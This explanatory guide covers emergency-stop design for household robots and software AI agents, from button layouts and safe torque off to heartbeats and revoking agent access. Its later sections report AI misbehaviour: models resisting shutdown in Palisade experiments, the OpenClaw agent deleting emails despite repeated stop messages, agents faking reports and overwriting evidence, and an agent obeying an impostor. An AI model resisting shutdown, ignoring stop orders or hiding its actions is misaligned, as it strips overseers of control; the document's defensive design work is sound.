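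Several humanoids use a combination of buttons on a remote that looks like a game controller as their stop control. According to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a German distributor, the operator presses L2 and B together. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree R1 User Manual* gives the same two buttons for the lighter R1, but the operator has to hold them for more than five seconds. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels more than 4 metres in that time.

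Someone who knows how to stop one Unitree robot may not know how to stop another. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree Go2 User Manual* gives a long press of L2 and B for the Go2 robot dog, while MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree B2 User Manual* gives L1 and A for the larger B2.

To trigger the emergency stop on AgiBot's X2, the operator has to press L1, R1 and Create on the remote at the same time, although the manual refers to an "emergency stop button". The remote has 16 buttons, not counting the sticks, which makes 560 possible combinations of three. One triggers the emergency stop and another makes the joints go slack more gently. Some of the others start a movement, so someone pressing buttons at random could make matters worse. For example, Create, R1 and the triangle button make a standing X2 wave its right arm, and Options, R1 and the down arrow make it strike with its right fist.

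LimX Dynamics' *Oli EDU User Manual* (2026) gives another three-button combination, L2, down and X, for a 55-kilogram humanoid. None of these combinations seems to satisfy ISO's rule that a single action must start an emergency stop. Unitree's earlier *Go1 User Manual* (2021) describes a simpler control for a robot dog, a separate stop remote with one working button, marked "OFF", though users had to stay within 10 metres of the robot with nothing in the way.

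These companies don't promise a stop that guests can use. MYBOTSHOP warns owners not to let untrained people operate the Unitree humanoids, and LimX Dynamics advises against anyone under 18 using Oli alone. A household can't keep to such conditions for long, yet MYBOTSHOP lists consumer applications among the uses of the R1 series.

1X sells NEO for the home. Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* explains that the owner can start a chore with a button or a spoken command. It is much harder to find out how a visitor would stop the robot. Anyone thinking of buying NEO, or a rival such as Figure AI's Figure 03, should ask to see the emergency stop work before paying.

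### Why a button on the back may be out of reach

A humanoid with Oli's proportions has shoulders 55 centimetres wide and arms 70 centimetres long, so its outstretched hand can sweep a circle with a radius of almost a metre. If the stop button were between its shoulder blades, an adult would have to come within arm's length of its back to press it, about 70 centimetres, which is well inside that circle.

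Standing behind the robot is not much safer than standing in front. Oli's waist turns 150 degrees to either side, which brings its arms round to the back, and its shoulders also let the arms swing backwards. LimX Dynamics tells people to stay at least 1 metre away while the robot is running, so no one can follow that advice while also pressing a button on its body. The workers who grabbed the dancing robot at the Haidilao restaurant had the same problem.

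Buttons on the robot's body are still worth having because someone it is holding or pressing against a wall cannot walk to another control. That person will probably be facing the robot, so a button only on its back would be in the wrong place. People further away need a control they can use without coming within reach of its arms.

### Making the stop recognisable and confirming that it worked

The red button on a yellow background used in factories is a sensible start, since some visitors will recognize it and red stands out on most robots. The word "STOP" should appear beside the yellow background in the household's language, in letters large enough to read from across the room. A small light helps people find the button at night. Families will dress their robots, so the instructions should warn them not to cover the buttons with an apron or a Halloween costume.

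After pressing the button, the person needs to know whether it worked. An earlier model of Stretch beeped and flashed when someone tapped the button on its head, according to the quick start guide *Stretch 2*. A beep and a light together are better than either alone, but a guest may think a flashing light means something is still wrong. Oli's remote shows the emergency stop's state as a 0 or a 1 on a screen less than 4 centimetres across. That is suitable for an engineer checking a fault, but the display is far too small for a frightened parent.

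Colour codes can also be too elaborate. *Emergency Halt Procedure*, the instructions for a research robot called Kangaroo, describes lights that blink red or yellow once the user releases the stop, blink green during recovery and turn solid green at the end. A colour-blind user might not be able to tell these stages apart. A home robot could play a short falling tone, say "stopped" and show a steady light that it uses for nothing else. It should do this only after it has stopped moving, because a beep that only confirms the button press could lead someone to step closer too soon.

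Owners who are away also need to know when someone has pressed the stop. The Whiz, a cleaning robot, sends an alert to a pager when someone presses its emergency stop, according to SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the machine in an emergency*. In a home, the alert could go to the owner's phone, so the owner would know to ask, for example, a babysitter what happened before releasing the stop.

### Children and disabled people

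Button combinations exclude many people. Someone with arthritis, a tremor or the use of only one hand may be unable to press three buttons at once. A single button is better if it needs little force and is wide enough to hit with a palm or an elbow. It can take more effort to release. Twisting it is difficult for people with weak hands, but nobody has to do it in a hurry.

A blind person cannot rely on a stop button's colour or light, and a button on a moving robot has no fixed position to remember. A wall button beside the door stays in one place, and a pendant is always in the same place on the body. The button should have a shape unlike anything else nearby. If it latches, a blind person can feel that it has been pressed because it stays down. The University of Melbourne's *Operation Basics* warns that its robot dog can drop to the ground loudly when someone stops it, which a blind person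 would hear. A robot that kneels gently needs to make a sound to signal that it has stopped.

Deaf people may not hear an accident or a spoken confirmation that the robot has stopped. Some do not speak, and speech recognition may fail for those who do. With a pendant that vibrates when the robot has halted, they don't have to watch the robot to know it has stopped.

People with severe motor disabilities may not be able to press anything. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) describes how many of them use eye-tracking or "sip-and-puff" devices, which respond to breath. According to the paper, eye-tracking systems sometimes select an object that the user merely happened to look at, and stress is one of the causes. Fatigue and drooping eyelids also reduce accuracy. Eye-tracking would therefore be least dependable in an emergency,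 and a breath or head switch that the person already uses every day is likely to be a better choice. Designers should test the switch with people who would rely on it. Most studies of eye-tracking controls, according to the same paper, recruit people without disabilities.

Children create a harder conflict, because a six-year-old who can reach the button in an emergency can also press it for fun many times a day. The usual remedies are a cover, a stiff spring or a long press, but these would slow down adults too. It is better to accept the extra stops and make them harmless. If the robot only kneels and waits, the family loses a few minutes each time a child plays with the button. Avoiding funny noises or movements when the robot stops will also make the game less attractive.

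If false stops happen too often, a family could get into the habit of resetting the robot without looking, or put the pendant away in a drawer. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya describe a similar problem in hospitals, "alarm fatigue", where staff who hear alarms constantly respond less to them. Designers can reduce false stops by placing wall buttons away from light switches and recessing the pendant's button slightly, so that a fingertip presses it but a table edge doesn't.

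People also need an ordinary way to interrupt the robot. The Whiz has separate buttons for pausing and for emergencies. FFTAI's *After Operation Completion* has users pause a robot with a "Stand" button and keep the emergency stop for cases such as abnormal movement or an imminent fall. AgiBot and Rainbow Robotics also tell owners not to use the emergency stop in everyday situations, on the X2 because all the joints lose their force and the robot collapses. An owner who follows this advice will never practise using the emergency stop. If a robot stops gently, the family can try every button once a week, which also reveals flat batteries.

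### Friendly looks and published weaknesses

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to hide the stop. Household robots sell partly because they look harmless, and a large red button on the chest suggests a machine that might go wrong. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO as soft-bodied and slow. The preference for a harmless look can lead to designs like Pepper's, where a soft cover smooths the neck and hides the emergency stop.

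Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya want home robots to demand as little attention as possible, but they also call for a simple and reliable way to switch a robot off, and for critical alerts that use sound, light and touch. Most people already keep a smoke detector at home for safety rather than looks. Similarly, a robot can be quiet and unobtrusive all day and still have a conspicuous stop, so designers don't need to hide the button.

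Satyress, a Californian company, is developing ThreeHalves, a remotely operated rescue robot more than six feet tall, with four legs, a human-like torso and attachments such as chainsaws. The company's website calls the robot "more dangerous than it looks" and explains how to disable it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026). People can stop it by piercing its air reservoirs. Лазовский's *В США создают робота-кентавра с козлиной головой для самой опасной работы* explains that the stop is entirely mechanical, with brakes and locks that engage and hold the robot still when the air pressure drops. Satyress also tells people where they can escape to, since ThreeHalves struggles with standard doorways and cannot turn round in some narrow hallways.

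ThreeHalves's openness is worth copying, even though ThreeHalves is still in development and some people online suspect it is an art project. Nobody should have to puncture a pressurised tank in a kitchen, but a maker of home robots could publish a single page for guests that shows where the buttons are, what the robot does when somebody presses one, and which doors or steps it cannot pass. Very few guests will look this up in advance, so it should also be on a card in the hall.

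### A recommended minimum set

A robot vacuum cleaner needs only a large button on top. For a robot heavy or strong enough to injure someone, the following controls cover the people and places that a single control would miss. Apps, gestures and touch sensors can be extras, but they should not replace any control on the list.

1. **One button on the front of the body and one on the back, both wired to the stop path.** Someone the robot is holding or pinning can probably reach one of them, and they still work if the radio fails.
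2. **A pendant with a single button,** for the adult in charge and for anyone who cannot easily walk to another control. In the example above, it shortens the robot's path by more than a metre.
3. **A button beside the door of every room in which the robot works,** about a metre above the floor. Guests can find it without going near the robot's arms, and wheelchair users and most schoolchildren can reach it.
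4. **The same stop sequence from every button,** so that no one has to compare their effects before pressing.
5. **Confirmation by light and sound, and by vibration on the pendant,** because any one of these signals would leave some users unsure whether the robot has stopped.
6. **The word "STOP" beside each button and a card for visitors in the hall.** Someone who doesn't know that a stop exists won't look for it.
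7. **The spoken word "stop" as a normal stop, from anyone and without a wake word.** A person carrying a baby or holding on to the robot has no free hand, and the other controls remain available if the robot fails to hear.

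## Deciding whether the stop should bypass the AI

A stop signal travels from the button to the motors along the stop path. The designer can route this path through the robot's AI, around the AI, or around every computer in the robot. The choice determines which faults can disable the button, and whether a robot that needs its motors to balance will stay upright when someone presses it.

Many humanoids contain two kinds of AI. A task model interprets requests and decides what the robot does next. Balance software, often a neural network trained in simulation, keeps the robot upright. A stop can easily bypass the task model, but bypassing the balance software is much harder.

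### Four routes from the button to the motors

Suppose a robot is pushing a chair towards a toddler, and a babysitter tries to stop it.

A spoken stop can go through the AI model that runs the robot's tasks. When a babysitter shouts "stop", speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the model reads the text and issues a stop command. This adds almost no cost because the robot already has the parts, and the model may also understand "stop, but don't drop the pan". But speech recognition can get the word wrong, and the model can take it as a remark to the child or carry on with the chore. If the model runs on a company's server, the stop won't work when the internet connection fails. If the model is overloaded, the stop will come late.

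An ordinary program on the main computer can detect the button press and command the motors to stop without consulting the task model. This takes some programming but little new hardware, and it normally works within a fraction of a second. But the stop program shares a processor, a power supply and updates with everything else on the computer. If the model has permission to change files or end programs there, it can also disable the stop.

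The button can be wired to a **safety controller**, a separate computer that orders a controlled halt and checks that the joints are slowing down. Once the motors have stopped or a time limit has passed, it cuts their torque, or turning force. If the main computer crashes, the robot may not slow down smoothly, but the safety controller still cuts the torque. Wrong settings, a bad update to the safety controller or damaged wiring can make it fail. The manufacturer pays for certified parts and extra sensors, and for a new assessment when the safety program changes.

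An emergency stop can bypass the AI with a switch between the battery and the motors. Pressing the button opens the switch without involving any program, so only electrical and mechanical faults can prevent it from working. The switch is cheap, but once the power is cut, the robot can no longer brake under control, support a load with its motors or balance.

| Fault | AI model | Stop program | Safety controller | Power switch |
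|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main computer crashes | Fails | Fails | Cuts torque, perhaps without a smooth halt | Works |
| Main computer overloaded | Responds late | May respond late | Cuts torque on time | Works |
| Misheard command | Fails | Works with a button | Works with a button | Works |
| Bad update | May fail | May fail | Works unless the update reaches it | Works |
| Lost network | Fails if the model runs on a server | Works from a wired button | Works from a wired button | Works from a wired button |
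| Model does not comply | Fails | Works if the model cannot alter the program | Works | Works |

### How safe torque off works

A safety controller usually cuts torque with a function called safe torque off, defined in IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in motor drives. The motors in most robot joints turn only while their drive electronics switch current between the windings in the right order. Six transistors typically do this for each motor, thousands of times a second. Safe torque off blocks the signals that turn the transistors on, often through two independent circuits, so the motor cannot drive the joint no matter what the software commands.

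The battery stays connected and the computers keep running, so the robot can still announce that it has stopped, alert the owner and record what happened. Anyone repairing it must still disconnect the battery, because parts of the drive remain live.

Safe torque off does not brake anything, so a wheel coasts and a raised arm sinks unless something else holds it. Used alone, the function gives a category 0 stop; used after a controlled halt, it completes a category 1 stop.

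It also allows one small movement. If two transistors in a drive short-circuit at the same time, a permanent-magnet motor can jerk by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With ten pole pairs and a 50:1 gearbox, that is 0.36 degrees at the joint, which moves the end of a 70-centimetre arm by about 4 millimetres. A designer can usually accept that, unless the robot's hand is holding a blade against something.

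### Checking that the button still works

Safety engineers use contacts that stay closed while the robot runs, so that faults are revealed even though people rarely press the button. A small current flows through the contacts, and the robot stops if a press, a cut cable or a loose plug interrupts it.

A short circuit is more dangerous because the current keeps flowing even when somebody presses the button. To detect this, the safety controller uses two contacts in the same button and sends brief test pulses down each line at different times. A pulse that appears on the wrong line shows that the wires are touching. If one contact opens and the other does not open within a set time, the controller stops the robot and blocks a reset until somebody repairs the fault.

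The relay that cuts the power needs checking too, because a heavy current can weld its contacts together. A second contact, mechanically linked to the main one, shows whether the relay has opened. The controller checks the second contact before every restart.

These electrical checks can miss a button whose head has come away from the contacts behind it. Some manufacturers fit an extra contact that opens when the parts separate, and pressing the button regularly to test it also reveals the fault. Suppose an unmonitored button develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If families test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of six months, so about 500 buttons in 100,000 homes would not work at any given time, compared with about 10 if families test weekly.

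### Heartbeats and a stop command that never arrived

A stop command sent wirelessly may never reach the robot. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in two trash barrels on hoverboard wheels. Hidden researchers drove the barrels around two New York plazas for a total of 20 hours, using gamepads over Wi-Fi. A barrel was supposed to move only while its driver held down a button, so letting go should have stopped it.

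In early tests, a barrel could drive out of range just before the stop command arrived. Its motor controller then kept executing the last message it had received, and the drivers' software could not stop it without a connection. The hold-to-run button was a good idea, but stopping should not have depended on the barrel receiving a message.

Bu and colleagues solved this with a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller board. The drivers' system sends commands continuously, even if the command is zero speed, and each one restarts the timer. If no command arrives for one second, the board shuts down the motors, whatever the previous command was. The team also suggests discarding commands that pile up during a delay, since the robot might otherwise carry out movements nobody wants any more.

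Engineers call this regular signal a heartbeat. A robot that needs one to keep moving will stop if the remote's battery dies, its transmitter crashes or a thick wall blocks the radio. Pressing the button should also send an explicit stop command, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the timer to run out when the connection is working.

One second is a long wait near a toddler, because a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second covers 0.8 metres before it starts to brake. But a shorter limit causes more false stops. The table assumes that a pendant sends a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds and that one message in a hundred gets lost at random.

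| Missed heartbeats before a stop | Delay | Distance at 0.8 m/s | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 0.10 s | 8 cm | About 7 an hour |
| 3 in a row | 0.15 s | 12 cm | About one in 14 hours |
| 4 in a row | 0.20 s | 16 cm | About one in 1,400 hours |

Waiting for two more missed messages adds 8 centimetres to the robot's stopping distance and removes nearly all the false stops. Real interference comes in bursts, for instance when someone switches on a microwave oven, so manufacturers need to measure it in actual homes.

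The heartbeat must also prove that the device sending it is still working. A crashed transmitter may repeat its last message indefinitely, so each message should carry a new number and the safety controller should reject repeats. Pairing each pendant with its robot prevents a neighbour's pendant from keeping the robot running.

The wearer may also go out shopping with the pendant. The robot should stop when the signal disappears, but the rest of the family may still want to use the robot. One solution is a charging dock where the wearer can deliberately sign the pendant off before leaving. The wired buttons would still work.

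On a humanoid, losing the heartbeat should start a controlled stop, not an immediate power cut.

### NimbRo's two stops

The wheeled NimbRo robot weighs about 140 kilograms and has a remote operator and two levels of stop. The wireless stop depends on working arm controllers because the motors have to hold the arms still, while the battery cut works without any computer.

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* explains that cutting power to the operator's station, which uses the same make of arm, makes mechanical brakes lock every joint. If the robot has similar brakes and a base that stays upright without power, an independent power cut has few drawbacks, though it also turns off the computer, which then cannot record what happens next.

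The automatic recovery systems would be less suitable for a home. The arms' own safety systems can stop them after a hard collision. The team modified the arms' firmware so that a program could restart them unless someone had triggered the manual emergency stop. A separate watchdog resets the main computer if it hangs, as happened once in testing, and the robot resumes operation in less than a minute.

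This made sense in a competition where the crew could not intervene without aborting the run, but at home, a robot that had just hit someone might start moving again on its own. The watchdog on the trash barrels shuts the motors down, while NimbRo's gets the robot working again. A home robot can use both, as long as restarting a computer never cancels a stop. NimbRo's rule that a manual stop blocks automatic recovery is worth copying, and a home robot should also apply it to protective stops after a collision.

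### The case for a completely separate stop

Even a main computer that rarely fails may be too unreliable to run the stop, because people press the button when something has gone wrong, and the computer may be the cause. Suppose a third of emergencies start with a fault in the main computer, and half of those faults also disable the stop program. One press in six would then fail, even if emergencies were very rare.

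The same reasoning applies to the task model. In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised. He thinks they should keep controls outside the model that limit what it can reach and do. One of these controls, which he compares to an emergency brake, lets an authorised person halt a model mid-task.

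Nadella was writing about AI inside companies, but the principle suits home robots too, since a robot's mistakes can injure people. His restriction to authorised people doesn't suit them, because a company can decide in advance who may stop an important system, while a home robot's stop has to work for anyone in the home, including a babysitter.

To keep the stop separate, the task model must not be able to update the safety controller or imitate its heartbeat. The ban on resets by the AI must also cover the robot's hands, which could twist a latched button on its body to release it. The safety controller should therefore ignore any reset until the torque is off, because the hands cannot move after that.

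### The case against simply cutting the power

A wheeled robot of NimbRo's weight, moving at 0.8 metres per second, has about 45 joules of kinetic energy. If brakes hold its arms, cutting the power adds no danger. A 66-kilogram humanoid has about 21 joules at the same speed, but falling over releases the 520 joules estimated earlier, 25 times as much. Cutting the humanoid's power may therefore create a greater danger than the one the stop was meant to end.

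A humanoid can be dangerous even when it is hardly moving. If it is crushing someone against a wall, it keeps pushing for as long as its motors have torque. If a controlled stop doesn't relieve the pressure, cutting the torque may do less harm than leaving it on, even though the robot could fall.

A balancing robot's controlled stop may fail, which is an argument for full independence, but cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall nearly every time. The simulated Unitree G1 described earlier stopped on its feet in 96.4 per cent of trials. Even if one emergency in five involved a fault that disabled the balance software, a similar robot would stay upright in about 77 per cent of stops (0.8 × 0.964). Real robots may do worse, but they would have to do much worse before an immediate power cut became the better choice for a heavy robot on its feet.

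### Does a safety controller settle it?

On a robot with a stable wheeled base, the stop can generally bypass the AI, because a safety controller can slow the wheels, apply the brakes and cut the torque with a short, fixed program.

A humanoid is different because it needs constant corrections to stay upright. If a neural network makes those corrections, the safety controller depends on AI for the first part of the stop. The humanoid stopping systems from Sun and colleagues and from Long and colleagues also use machine learning. A safety controller can guarantee that the motors lose torque, but not that the robot will be kneeling by then.

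The stop should therefore bypass the task model completely but keep using the balance software under supervision. The balance software should run on its own computer so that a crash in the task model doesn't affect it, and that computer should have no internet connection. The manufacturer should freeze the balance software's settings and repeat the stopping tests before making any change to those settings.

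The supervision has to be fast. Suppose the balance computer freezes while the robot is leaning by 2 degrees, with its joints locked and its weight concentrated 0.9 metres above the floor. The lean then grows approximately as 2° × cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 seconds. It reaches 10 degrees in about 0.7 seconds and 30 degrees in about 1 second, so the one-second watchdog that worked for the trash barrels would be far too slow. The safety controller should check for a heartbeat from the balance computer every few milliseconds and have its own tilt sensor.

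If the balance software fails, the robot needs a fallback that requires no software. One option is a relay that connects each motor's windings together. The motor then acts as a generator, which slows the joint's movement as the robot collapses. Engineers would need to test this collapse with dummies, because the added resistance in the joints can make it harder to pull someone free.

A fixed deadline for cutting torque would not suit a robot that has to keep its motors powered until, say, someone takes a bowl of hot soup from it. The safety controller could let the robot wait as long as the joints stay still, the tilt stays small, the balance computer keeps sending its heartbeat signal and the battery has enough charge to kneel. If one of these conditions is about to fail, the robot should start lowering itself.

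The safe way to stop may also depend on information that only the task model has, such as whether the robot is holding soup or supporting a person. The designer can have the model report this before each task, and the safety controller can store it along with a stop state chosen from a short approved list. When somebody presses the button, the controller uses the stored stop state without consulting the model. If the report is missing, out of date or inconsistent with the force sensors, the controller uses a default stop state. A wrong report can still lead to the wrong stop state, but the model cannot prevent the stop.

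Buyers should ask which parts of the stop the manufacturer's performance level covers. A claim of level d may apply only to the path from the button to the torque cut. It would then not cover how reliably the robot kneels first, which matters more to someone standing next to it.

### Training the AI to accept being stopped

Another approach is to train the AI not to resist. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any breach as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). This is meant to prevent a model from taking dangerous steps to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the company would train its models on the code after six weeks of public feedback.

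*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, so a robot designer cannot yet rely on that document as evidence that a trained model will stop.

Experiments give reasons for caution about a stop that relies on the AI. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes similar behaviour in an earlier Palisade software experiment to unclear instructions, because the behaviour disappeared when the prompt gave shutdown clear priority.

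A stop designer needs to know how reliably a model shuts down more than why it sometimes doesn't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites an experiment in which a prompt telling models to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But designers cannot expect a family to word an instruction carefully during an emergency, and a manufacturer that changes its model has to test it again.

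Testing also has limits. If a model complies in all of 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 100,000 robots were each stopped once a week, that rate would mean about 15,600 failures a year. The estimate assumes that the trials resemble real homes, which is hard to ensure for a model that responds to everything people say and do around it.

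Training the model to accept being stopped is still worthwhile, because a separate circuit helps only after someone has reached a control. A robot can delay that by walking away, blocking a doorway or arguing. A model with this training is less likely to do so, and it can also respond sensibly to a normal request to stop. A small speech recogniser can send the single word "stop" directly to the stop program, bypassing the task model.

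Nadella's position is compatible with Microsoft's code. Training should reduce how often people need the emergency stop, and external controls cover the cases where training fails. Constantin reports that Nadella doesn't think a model provider's assurances relieve a company of responsibility for what it deploys. A robot manufacturer that buys its task model from another company should take the same view.

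### Choosing a stop path

The limits in this table are engineering judgements, and a manufacturer should adjust them after testing its own robot. A strong arm, a blade or a hot load can make even a light robot dangerous. The AI can receive a message after the stop so that it can explain what it left unfinished, but none of the stops in the table requires its agreement.

| Mass | Top speed near people | Balance without power | Recommended stop path |
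|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 kg | Up to 0.5 m/s | Stable | Power switch |
| 5–40 kg, no strong arm | Up to 0.8 m/s | Stable | Monitored power switch with brakes, or a safety controller |
| Over 40 kg, or any mass with a strong arm | Up to 0.8 m/s | Stable | Safety controller: controlled halt, brakes, then safe torque off; covered battery switch for use afterwards |
| Under 5 kg | Up to 0.5 m/s | Falls | Power switch, only if drop tests with a child-sized dummy show that the fall is harmless |
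| 5 kg or more, four legs | Up to 0.8 m/s | Sinks or collapses | Safety controller: halt, lower the body with damped joints, then safe torque off |
| 5 kg or more, two legs | Up to 0.8 m/s | Falls | Safety controller supervising a separate balance computer: halt, kneel or sit, then safe torque off; damping as a fallback |
| Any | Above the limit for its row | Any | Reduce the speed near people before choosing a stop path |

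## Stopping an AI agent that acts through software

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source software that can work around the clock, and she ran it on a Mac mini. She told it not to act without her permission. It began deleting emails anyway, and she tried to stop it from her phone.

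Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the chat. Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent there.

Accounts of the damage differ, though nobody disputes that the stop messages failed. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, but in an AI-written summary. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete them.

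Yue completed most of the steps where untrained people fail. She noticed the problem, felt entitled to intervene and told the agent to stop about a minute after asking what it was doing. Her attempt failed because she was using a chat window, which had no direct connection to the program deleting the email.

An agent is harder to stop than a robot in other ways too. Anyone in the room can see a robot walking towards a toddler, but an agent can delete email without anyone noticing. Yue at least saw her agent's commands in the chat. The work may also be spread across her computer, a company's server and the email service, so stopping one part can leave another running. Stopping a robot usually prevents further harm, but stopping an agent doesn't retrieve an email that has already reached the wrong person.

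### Why a chat message is a weak stop

Agents work in a loop: they make a plan, use a tool, check the result and repeat (TWiT.tv, *What Is an AI Agent?*, 2026). The AI model only produces text. When it writes an instruction to delete an email, for example, an ordinary program carries it out. Typing "stop" only adds to the text that the model processes before it writes its next instruction, so it has no direct effect on the program.

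A message telling the agent to stop may arrive too late, because many agents read new messages only between steps, and one step can be a loop that deletes email for several minutes. Even if the message arrives in time, the model may produce another delete command. Perez writes that an instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs", however firmly it is worded. In experiments that Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything the user types.

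An agent can also lose an instruction. Yue's inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Compaction removed her order to wait for permission. The same instruction had worked well on a small practice inbox, probably because the conversation never grew long enough to be condensed. Compaction explains why the agent started deleting email, but not why it continued after four new messages. Those messages may have been queued until a step ended, or the model may have processed them and continued.

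The agent may not have been defending itself. Perez cites a test built from realistic, harmless tasks in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest motives for misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent. A more common failure is drift, where an agent takes a series of steps that each look sensible until it does something nobody wanted.

Chat can also make an agent too obedient. In another case from Perez, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Shutting down for a stranger is a nuisance, but deleting the files and handing over the privileges were far worse. An app can therefore accept a stop with few checks, as long as the stop doesn't delete or transfer anything, and require proof of identity before the agent resumes.

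An AI model's request to send an email has no effect until a program with access to the account executes it, so a reliable stop acts on that program. Perez points out that revoking a password or digital key, closing the account or cutting the connection works whatever the model writes. This is like designing a robot's stop to bypass the robot's AI.

People will still type "stop", because the chat window is already open. The app should catch the word before it reaches the model and halt the program directly. Simple word matching would have caught two of Yue's messages but missed "Do not do that". A safer design holds back all new actions whenever the user writes anything during a task, until the app has dealt with the message. This delays the task by a few seconds when the message turns out to be harmless.

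Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, asks the user to approve some actions. If the user sends a new message instead of answering, the request closes and the action does not go ahead, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*.

### What a complete stop has to do

One press should start the following steps in this order.

1. **Block new actions.** The program that carries out the model's requests should refuse all of them from this moment. This takes a fraction of a second and prevents the problem from growing during the remaining steps.

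2. **Cancel actions in progress.** The program should break off a loop after the current item and discard email that is still waiting to go out. A few actions, such as submitting a payment, are safer to finish than to interrupt. They need a time limit of a few seconds.

3. **End helper agents and scheduled jobs.** An agent may have passed parts of its task to other agents, which can keep working after the first one halts. It may also have work planned for later. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run at a chosen time and others that start when something happens in an app, such as an incoming message. If a trigger of this kind survives the stop, the next email could set the work going again.

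4. **Withdraw access to accounts.** This resembles cutting a robot's motor power after a controlled halt. It comes after cancellation because the program may need the account to release, say, a hotel reservation. If the program doesn't confirm within a few seconds that it has halted, the app should withdraw access anyway.

5. **Keep a record.** The log should list what the model requested, what the program completed and what was still under way. The agent must not be able to edit it. In a case study that Perez cites, AI agents threatened with dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data that would have exposed them.

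6. **Show what was done and what can be undone.** The user needs to see which actions finished, which the app cancelled and which have an unknown result, with an undo button beside each one that the app can reverse. The word "stopped" should appear only after the program has confirmed the halt.

As with a robot, the stop should cancel the task, not pause it. The company Restate makes software that runs long tasks for agents and lets an agent clean up before a cancelled task ends.

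No single company can carry out all six steps. The entries in this table are engineering judgements.

| Step | App maker | Operating system on the user's device | Email or payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | Yes, in the program that executes requests | Only if the agent runs on that device | Can refuse the agent's requests |
| Cancel actions in progress | Yes, between items | Can end the program, but without tidying up | Can hold unsent email or cancel a pending payment |
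| End helpers and schedules | Those that the app started | Those on the device | Only forwarding rules or repeat payments in the account |
| Withdraw access | Can delete its own copy of the key | Can block files and network connections | Yes, for every copy of the key |
| Keep a record | Requests, actions and results | Which programs ran, and when | What actually reached the account |
| Show and undo | Yes, with the services' help | Can restore local files from a backup | Can restore deleted email or refund a payment |

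The email or payment service is the best place to withdraw access because it can block the agent's requests even if the app has crashed or someone has copied its key. But the service has no information about the rest of the task. Withdrawing access may also take time, since some services issue temporary passes that stay valid until they expire. An app maker should find out how long each service takes to cut off access before promising an immediate stop.

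Dividing the work in this way can leave users with a stop button that does nothing. Slack, a workplace chat service, can show a stop button while an agent is working. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, pressing it sends a notice to the agent's software, which should then stop the work, clean up and confirm. If the agent's maker hasn't signed up for these notices, users instead see a loading indicator they can't click. That is better than a button that doesn't work, but the person watching still can't stop the agent.

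Withdrawing access by hand is too slow for an emergency. To disconnect Manus, another AI agent, from a Facebook account, a user has to log in and click through four more screens or buttons, according to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*. Someone whose agent has access to email, a calendar and a bank card may have to find three such menus while the agent is still working. The app's stop button should send all the requests to withdraw access at once.

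### What current agents offer

The broadest survey of stop functions, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four ran autonomously but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw them from service, which would tempt an employee to leave one faulty agent running rather than halt everyone's work.

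AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers based these figures on public information and did no experimental testing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 agents' makers sent substantive comments. Any of the four agents without a documented stop might therefore have had a working one, and some of the 20 documented stops might have worked badly. Staufer and colleagues found that users of two agents that operate a web browser, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene until the task was finished.

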